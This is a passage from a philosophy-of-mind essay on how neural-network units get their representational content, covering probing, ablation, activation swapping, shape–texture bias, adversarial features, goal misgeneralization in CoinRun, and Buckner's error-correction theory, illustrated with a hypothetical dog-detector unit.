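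Suppose the network also controlled a delivery robot, and training had connected R alone to the brakes. Braking would be right whether a dog or a car front was there. Researchers could check this connection by changing R's activation without changing the other units. For braking, R would then be a single bearer of content, such as "dog or car front" or "obstacle". If the content were "obstacle", R's response to a fox on the pavement would be correct, although it would still contribute to an incorrect "dog" output.

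## Testing what a detector's signal is used for

Researchers could test whether R controls a robot's brakes by changing R's activation and watching the brakes, but theories of content differ on whether the result would bear on what R represents. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, R's content depends partly on what happens in the parts of the network that receive its signal. On theories based on correlation or asymmetric dependence, it depends only on what causes R to fire. Experiments cannot settle which theory is right, but they can measure the downstream effects that some of the theories rely on.

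### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers place on representation into experiments on language models. She divides a network at one layer. The part before it turns an input into a list of activations, and the part after it turns the activations into an output, which is better or worse at some chosen task. The activations represent a property of the inputs, such as whether a noun is singular, if they meet three criteria:

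- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

The test for information uses a probe, a small second program that learns to predict the property from the activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones. For activations *h* and a property *Z*, another way to write mutual information is

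*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A low error therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. For example, the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog is about 0.47 bits, given that 10% do. A probe that received only R's firing or silence could reduce this to about 0.20 bits, so R carries information about dogs. But R also carries information about "dog or car front", and about the other combinations considered earlier.

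To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers change its activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both to about 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it might do worse at the task, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

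To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activations in the other direction, so that the probes' classifications become more accurate. If the model's output then improves in a way that fits the property, the original activations misrepresented it. Suppose a model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

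*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes. A researcher who only wants to know whether a network represents something may not need it. But the disjunction problem is about which responses are errors, so the third criterion matters most here.

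### Erasing one property and damaging another

Removing information about one property without affecting others is hard. One standard method, iterative null space projection, trains a simple probe for the property, deletes the directions in activation space that the probe relies on, and trains another probe on what is left. It repeats this until no such probe succeeds. Harding objects that the procedure does not protect other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones. If the output gets worse, the cause may be the loss of the property under study or damage to a different one.

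In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for dogs, car fronts and trees are 120 degrees apart. Deleting the dog direction reduces the dog score for a dog from 1 to 0, as intended, but it also reduces the car score for a car front, and the tree score for a tree, from 1 to 0.75. If the network then made mistakes about cars, it would seem to have been using information about dogs to recognise cars. Harding notes that some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than activations, as there are in superposition.

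The method also removes only what simple, linear probes can detect, so a more complex probe may still recover the property. Harding nevertheless thinks it gives coarse-grained evidence about use. She suggests improving it by also training probes for likely confounding properties and penalising any change to the activations that alters those probes' outputs. Researchers can also compare the damage the method causes with the damage from deleting randomly chosen directions.

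### Unused information and selective units

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model used the information. Similarly, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. In R's network, a probe might learn to tell foxes from dogs by the small difference between their activation patterns, even though the network's output for both is "dog".

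A more direct test of use is ablation, which means switching off a unit by fixing its activation, usually at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to find out whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the most important. They measured selectivity as

(*m* − *o*) ÷ (*m* + *o*),

where *m* is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and *o* is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from ablation (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do *less* damage. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective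 units might be misleading, but they had tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as fur.

They had also measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured the damage to each class separately. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, switching off a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. In another network, switching off a unit for wheels did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. A unit's selectivity was still a poor guide to the overall damage from switching it off, but a good guide to the largest damage to any one class.

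Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found the same pattern with groups of units. They tested how well a network could tell ski resorts from other places, a task on which guessing gives 50%:

| Units switched off, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
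| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ablation is good evidence that the network used these units to recognise ski resorts, but not that the tree unit *represents* ski resorts. An ablation identifies a task to which a unit contributes, and the unit may represent something quite different.

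To test whether networks need selective units, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that penalised selectivity during training. In one network, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and in another, accuracy rose by more than 2%. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that selectivity in single neurons may therefore be a red herring. But this result is compatible with the ablations. A network with a bed unit can depend on it to recognise bedrooms, even if training could have produced another network that recognises them without one. Whether R's signal matters therefore depends on the network R is in.

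### Compensation and causal role

Ablation can make a unit seem less important than it is. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if several units carry the same signal, removing any one of them may have little effect. Other parts of the network may also change their activity in response to the removal. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who switched off components of language models and found that later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input.

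Suppose R's network had a unit for floppy ears that R normally suppressed. If a researcher switched R off while the network processed a photograph of a dog, the ear unit would become active and could raise the "dog" score enough to keep the answer correct. The researcher might conclude that the network did not use R, although it uses R on every ordinary photograph of a dog. Holding the ear unit at the activation it had with R on would reveal R's contribution. Another check, proposed by Harding, is to look for the effect in the next layer, before later layers can compensate for it.

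An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. According to Hu and colleagues, the sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits. The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's signal. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero.

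Even if changing a component reliably affects a network's behaviour, that doesn't establish what the component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which a component has if changing it changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the particular operation it performs. If the network misses dogs when R is off, R might be supplying evidence of a dog, or it might be raising every score whenever a photograph contains one large object. Turning R off would cause missed dogs in either case, but only in the second would it also lower the scores for boats and teapots. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating the supposed role in advance and working out which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

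Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither a probe nor an ablation shows that researchers have found *the* mechanism, because other hypotheses may fit the same results. A probe shows only that a property is decodable, and an ablation shows that a change has an effect under the conditions tested.

### Exchanging R's activation

Instead of switching R off, a researcher can give it the activation it had on a different photograph. R then takes a value that it also takes in ordinary use, and its effects on the two outputs show what each does with the signal. Nobody has run this test on R, which is invented, but its results follow from a few assumptions. Suppose that

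"dog" score = R + fur unit, and "car" score = R + wheel unit,

and that the network gives a label only if its score is above 4. All three units have the same activations as before, with R at 2.8 for the dog, 2.3 for the fox and 3.0 for the car front. A photograph of a teapot leaves R almost silent, at 0.5. The fur and wheel units keep their original activations throughout, so any change in the scores comes from R.

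| Photograph | Source of R's activation | "Dog" score | "Car" score | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 5.8 | 2.8 | dog |
| Dog | Fox | 5.3 | 2.3 | dog |
| Dog | Car front | 6.0 | 3.0 | dog |
| Dog | Teapot | 3.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Fox | Fox | 5.0 | 2.3 | dog |
| Fox | Dog | 5.5 | 2.8 | dog |
| Fox | Teapot | 3.2 | 0.5 | none |
| Car front | Car front | 3.0 | 6.0 | car |
| Car front | Dog | 2.8 | 5.8 | car |
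| Car front | Teapot | 0.5 | 3.5 | none |

Swapping the activations for the dog and the fox changes the scores slightly but leaves the labels unchanged. R's response to the fox therefore affects the "dog" output like a somewhat weaker version of its response to the dog. The activations for the dog and the car front are just as interchangeable, so the network can use R's response to a dog to label a car, provided that the wheel unit is active. Substituting the teapot's activation removes the label in every case, which shows that both outputs depend on R.

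The exchanges with the teapot also work as a version of Harding's test for misrepresentation. If R represents "dog", it should be silent for both the fox and the car front, so silencing it should improve the output in both cases. It does for the fox, where it removes a wrong label, but for the car front it removes a right label and makes the output worse. This fits the reading on which R means "dog or car front" and misrepresents only the fox. However, the exchange doesn't meet Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone, because R outputs a single number and nobody can remove what it conveys about dogs without also removing what it conveys about cars.

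Harding also argues that exchanging an activation for one from a different case corrects it only if the replacement is itself correct. A researcher who treats the teapot's activation as the right one for a fox already assumes that R should be silent for foxes. If R meant "dog or fox", silencing it would replace a true signal with a false one, and the label would still improve.

### What the theories make of the results

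The theories differ in which experiments they count as evidence about R's content. They also differ about a hypothetical case in which R fires at car fronts exactly as it does now, but the "car" score never changes when R does, either in the exchanges or during training.

| Theory | Experiments that bear on R's content | If the "car" output had never used R |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Recording R's firing on many photographs | R's content stays the same |
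| Asymmetric dependence | Breaking the links between R and its causes | R's content stays the same |
| Producer-based (Neander) | Finding out why training kept each response | Car fronts are no longer part of the content |
| Consumer-based (Millikan, Papineau) | Finding out what each output needs from R | Car fronts are no longer part of the content |

A correlation theorist would consider the exchanges irrelevant, because they don't change the statistics of R's ordinary firing. A defender of asymmetric dependence would also look upstream, at how changes to R's weights affect its responses. Neither theory predicts anything about the scores in the exchange table.

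On Neander's theory, the downstream effects matter indirectly, as evidence of why training kept R's responses. Repeating the exchanges on copies of the network saved during training would give better evidence. If silencing R on car fronts raised the loss in those copies, R's response to car fronts was lowering the loss, which would explain why training kept it. For Millikan's theory, the same experiments would show which outputs relied on R, and a researcher could then ask what had to be in the photograph for each output to succeed.

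Exchanging R's activations cannot settle the disagreement between Neander and Millikan about a fox that looks exactly like a dog. R's activation is 2.8 for both the fox and the dog, so the exchange changes nothing, and both theories fit every score.

### Which effects count as successes

The exchange table lists labels but does not mark any of them right or wrong, so we need a standard from outside the experiment to call the fox's label a mistake. In the earlier case of foxes labelled as dogs, a network with the same weights would produce the same scores in every row. Silencing R on the fox would then remove a right label, so by Harding's test R's response would not be an error.

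Harding supplies the standard by stipulating a task and a measure of how good each output is. *Representation in large language models* accepts this for particular applications but argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a chosen task. The objection is serious for R, because choosing the wildlife charity's task instead of the original one would change what counts as an error. Harding does not claim to have avoided this problem. She says that her criteria are not a full theory of representation and do little to determine exactly which content a state has.

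Theories based on function take the standard from training instead, and a researcher could confirm from the training records that labelling the fox "dog" raised the loss. But no measurement of R's effects could establish these theories' claim that a rise in the loss makes R's signal *false*, and not just unhelpful.

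## Causes that training never separated

If training gives a detector its function, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, the training records can show that R's response to a fox is an error, because the training included foxes and penalised R for responding to them. But the records can't distinguish between causes that always occurred together in training. Suppose that every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, and that no other photograph showed grass or doglike fur. A unit would have earned the same reward whether it responded to dogs, to dogs on grass or just to the texture of doglike fur, so its past success can't determine which of these it represents.

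### Why the training record cannot choose

A unit with three incoming signals shows the difficulty exactly. Let

activation = *a* × shape + *b* × texture + *c* × grass,

where each signal is 1 for every training photograph of a dog and 0 for every other photograph. If *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 3, the activation is 3 for every dog. It makes no difference whether the weights are 3, 0 and 0, or 0, 3 and 0, or 1, 1 and 1, because the network gives the same answers in each case. Training also pushes each weight in proportion to its signal, so it pushes these three equally and preserves whatever differences the random starting weights had.

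A stronger signal would gain an advantage even if it were no better a sign of a dog. If the texture signal were 2 and the shape signal 1, and both weights started at zero, the texture weight would grow twice as fast. Texture would then contribute four times as much as shape to the activation.

The candidate contents come apart only on new photographs:

| Photograph that makes the unit fire | "dog" | "dog on grass" | "doglike texture" |
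|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, as in training | true | true | true |
| Dog on sand | true | false | true |
| Rug with doglike fur | false | false | true |

This creates a dilemma for theories that derive content from history:

1. "Dog", "dog on grass" and "doglike texture" agree on every training photograph, so the rewards favoured them equally.
2. If we count only the differences that training tested, the content is coarse, something like "has at least one of the marks of a training dog".
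3. New things usually set the unit off by having one of those marks. Its firings are then rarely false, and firing at the rug is no mistake.
4. If the content is "dog", firing at the rug is a mistake. But the rewards did not favour "dog", so something else must justify choosing it.

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) raises a similar dilemma for Dretske. He requires a state to indicate a property with certainty during learning, which gives the state a definite content but rules out the mistakes that real learners make. If weaker indication is enough, the state indicates many properties to some degree, and nothing selects one of them as its content.

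Neander's answer to Fodor helps separate the dog from the grass, because properties that always occur together can still have different effects. An experimenter could replace the grass with sand in the training photographs. If the unit's activation stayed the same, the unit was not responding to grass, which would rule out "dog on grass". But the same method favours the dog's look over the dog, since the unit responds to dogs only through their look, and this leads back to a coarse content. Artiga's rule favours "dog", because being a dog explains why the shape and the fur occur together, but the rewards did not depend on that fact.

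### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs an elephant's outline and its skin nearly always appear together. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated them with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their images had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, using only originals that all four of their networks classified correctly. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

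| Who or what classified the images | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Shape and texture coincide so closely in ImageNet that a network can do well without using overall shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape in 81% of its answers.

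When an elephant detector in the original network fires at the cat with elephant skin, one could say that it represents elephants and has made an error. One could also say that it represents elephant texture, which is in the picture, so the firing is correct and only the label "elephant" is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues told their human participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and the networks' training had not supplied a right answer either.

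*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these networks depend mainly on texture. It points out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. Burgert and colleagues weakened shape and texture one at a time instead of setting them against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which disrupts overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts, it kept 28%, while a ResNet-50 trained by more modern methods kept 62% and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape.

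Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape's category for 4% of the images and the texture's for 21%. The percentage of shape-or-texture answers that followed shape also doesn't show how often a network recognised either one. A network that names the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% scores 80%, the same as one that names them for 80% and 20%. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that conflict images show which cue a network follows when the two disagree, and that a network may still encode shape when its answer follows texture.

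These results weaken the case that the detector represents elephant texture, but they don't establish that it represents elephants. If it responds to local shapes, such as the edge of an ear, it could represent either those shapes or elephants, because the two also occurred together in training.

### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers had to make unnatural images for the experiments on shape and texture, but in a computer game they can separate two things by moving one of them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The network, or agent, received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

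When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the problem much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later reached coins anywhere in the level.

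Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the estimate from the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. This estimate did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The same rewards had therefore made one part of the network sensitive to direction and another sensitive to the wall.

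Suppose some internal signal sends the agent to the right. If the signal means "the coin is that way", it is false whenever the coin is elsewhere. Millikan's theory seems to support this reading, because every past success consisted of reaching a coin in that direction. If the signal means "the end of the level is that way", it is still true, and the agent fails only because the end no longer has a coin. Neander's theory seems to support this second reading, because the tests suggest that the agent was responding to direction all along. That evidence is imperfect, because the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin still had some influence.

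The rule that calculated the reward mentioned only the coin, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the agent received the rewards and not the rule. A rule that gave a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level would have produced exactly the same rewards in training.

Appearance alone can create the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either it mistook the gem for its target, or its target had been "something yellow" all along.

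### Patterns that people cannot see

People can at least name the coin, the wall and the colour yellow. Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that networks confidently mislabel, may depend on patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, count a measurable property of an image as useful if it correlates with the correct label. With *y* as +1 or −1 for the label and *f*(*x*) as the property's value, shifted so that it averages zero, this means that

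average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0.

A property is useful but *non-robust* if small, deliberate changes to the pixels can destroy or reverse this correlation. To test whether a network can learn from such properties alone, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took a training photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a label at random, for example "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until a trained network answered "cat". People still saw a dog.
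3. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They also made a version that gave every picture in a given class the same wrong label, so whatever people could see in the pictures pointed to a wrong answer.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
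|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The new networks must therefore have learned something from the altered pictures that also predicts the labels of ordinary ones.

When a cat detector fires at an altered picture of a dog, it may be making an error about cats, since the hidden pattern in the picture was rewarded in training only because it accompanied cats, or it may be correctly detecting the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues favour something like the second view. They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other property that predicts the label, so the vulnerability to such pictures is a "human" phenomenon. Their argument shows that the network has no basis for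 favouring ears over the hidden pattern, but not that the detector represents either of them rather than the cat.

The second reading also holds only if the pattern is a genuine sign of cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such signs from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. If a bug makes a cat detector fire, the detector may not have detected any useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns are real features, on the grounds that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

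Where the patterns are genuine, people might lack the concepts to describe a unit's content accurately. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers networks that succeed by using features that generalize well but for which people have no concept. "Cat" would be only the nearest available word for what such a unit tracks.

### Agreement between networks

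If separately trained networks organise pictures in the same way, their agreement might seem to show what they represent. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks grow more alike because they all approximate the same underlying reality, an idea they called the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". The evidence comes from measuring how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checking whether the pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in another.

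Landau and Keren argue that this method cannot solve the disjunction problem because it only compares patterns of correlation. For example, one network might respond only to outlines and another only to textures. On ordinary photographs, both would treat two elephants as alike and an elephant and a cat as different. They would agree perfectly because shape and texture always go together in those photographs, but they would disagree about a cat with elephant skin.

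Networks can also make the same mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues think that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned the same hidden patterns. Some of the measured agreement between networks may be accidental. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved in a 2026 paper that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, much of the agreement disappeared, though more modest, local similarities remained.

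### Content that depends on correcting errors

Buckner seeks the missing justification in future error correction. On his theory, a state represents the property that such correction would probably make it track better, if it changed the state at all. The learner must be able to discover its errors, but it doesn't need an ideal training period in which it is right.

Buckner's example is a plastic duck. An animal's "duck" state leads it to expect quacking and feathers. When the decoy neither quacks nor has feathers, the mismatch changes the state, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. The animal does not need to know that the object is a decoy, because it only compares what it predicted with what it perceives. Changes that reduce such mismatches tend to last, so over time the state tracks ducks more closely. This is also Buckner's answer to the charge of circularity, because the error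 signal comes from the mismatch, which the animal can calculate without already knowing what the state represents.

Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so this can't count as an error by comparison with earlier, more accurate use. On Buckner's theory, her mental state already meant "cat" and she was wrong about the tiger, because she would probably learn the difference, as most children do. He accepts that in other circumstances such a state might come to track tigers instead, or split into two, and would then have a different content.

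An experiment with ravens shows how the theory could separate properties that have always occurred together. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when a rival watches them. They might represent that the rival can *see* them, or they might represent only the direction of its gaze. In 2016, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to find food by spying through a peephole. Later, the ravens hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker behind it played the sounds of another raven. The ravens behaved as if a rival were watching, although they could see no gaze. Buckner concludes that they had represented seeing all along, because they could use a new sign of being seen, but some critics remain unconvinced.

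Buckner's theory resembles several others. Mark Bickhard emphasised error correction in 1993. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2019 that a system's own checks for error give its representations a distinctive role. They require only that the system can detect an error, whereas Buckner also requires that it tends to change in ways that make the error less likely.

Buckner's theory leaves open what a detector represents if its future is no more varied than its past. He quotes William James, who doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. If dogs continued to appear only on grass, no prediction would fail, and correction could not separate the dog from the grass. Two identical units with identical pasts could also have different contents because only one was about to encounter dogs on beaches. This resembles Dennett's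 coin detector, except that the content now depends on what the device will encounter later.

### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

R's weights stay fixed after training, so it would fire at the same fur rug every time. Buckner holds that neither a simple bacterium nor a frog that will snap at pellets forever has the kind of content his theory describes. He also denies that any system's content can be finer than the distinctions it could learn to make. By this reasoning, the frozen R has at most a simpler kind of content, such as a certain look.

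Freezing a network leaves its weights unchanged, so it seems odd that freezing could change what its units represent. A defender could count the training program as part of the system, since R would change again if training resumed. But R's corrections come from labels that people supply, and Buckner excludes correction by an outside supervisor, because the supervisor already knows the content the theory is supposed to explain. So R would lack this kind of content even during training.

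A frozen network might still detect its own errors. Suppose the moving-camera network described earlier set off an alarm whenever it failed to predict the next view. The alarm might satisfy Bielecka and Miłkowski's requirement, but it would not satisfy Buckner's, because the network would make the same mistake the next time.

If the camera network kept learning, it could separate dogs from grass without any labels. When it saw a dog at the beach, it might predict grass as the camera turned, and seeing sand instead would weaken the connection between its dog detector and grass. In this case, Buckner's theory gives a good reason to prefer "dog" to "dog on grass".

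Continued learning less clearly solves the problem of the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it went on learning, without any information about rewards, in levels where the coin had moved. But seeing a coin away from the end of the level shows only that the two can be in different places, not which of them the earlier rewards depended on, so something in the learning method had to favour the coin.

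### R and the wolf

No wolf appeared in R's training. Suppose that a wolf now produces a snout signal of 0.95 and a fur signal of 0.9. With the weights used earlier,

R's activation = 2 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.8,

which is the same as for a typical dog. R fires, the fur unit fires too, and the network answers "dog". Training penalised this response to foxes, but it never rewarded or penalised it for wolves.

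On Neander's theory, the firing is probably true, because the wolf has the look that R came to respond to. On theories based on use, the answer depends on what was present when R helped the "dog" output succeed. A dog was present each time, but so was a member of the genus *Canis*, which includes wolves as well as dogs but not the red fox. If the foxes in training were red foxes, "dog or car front" and "*Canis* or car front" fit the whole record equally well. The response to the wolf is false if R has the first content and true if it has the second.

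A rule that excludes wolves because they never contributed to R's success would also exclude salukis if training included none. R would then be wrong to classify a saluki as a dog, even though it is one. To include salukis and exclude wolves, we have to group salukis with the dogs in the training data. The people who labelled the photographs would have grouped them that way, but because training included no wolves, their refusal to call a wolf a dog never affected R's weights.

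Looking to the future instead makes the answer depend on what happens next:

| What happens next | What R comes to track, besides car fronts | R's first response to the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| R's weights stay frozen | No change | Not an error about dogs |
| Training resumes, with wolves labelled "wolf" | Dogs | Error |
| Training resumes, with wolves labelled "dog" | Dogs and wolves | Correct |
| The network learns to predict behaviour, and wolves behave differently from dogs | Probably dogs | Error |

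The two rows with new labels show what would follow if outside correction counted, though Buckner denies that it does. The last row is the only one in which the network learns the difference on its own, as the child at the zoo eventually would. Even there, the wolf has to do something that the network would not have predicted of a dog. If dogs and wolves led to all the same predictions, the network would save resources by continuing to treat them alike, and R's first response to the wolf would be correct.
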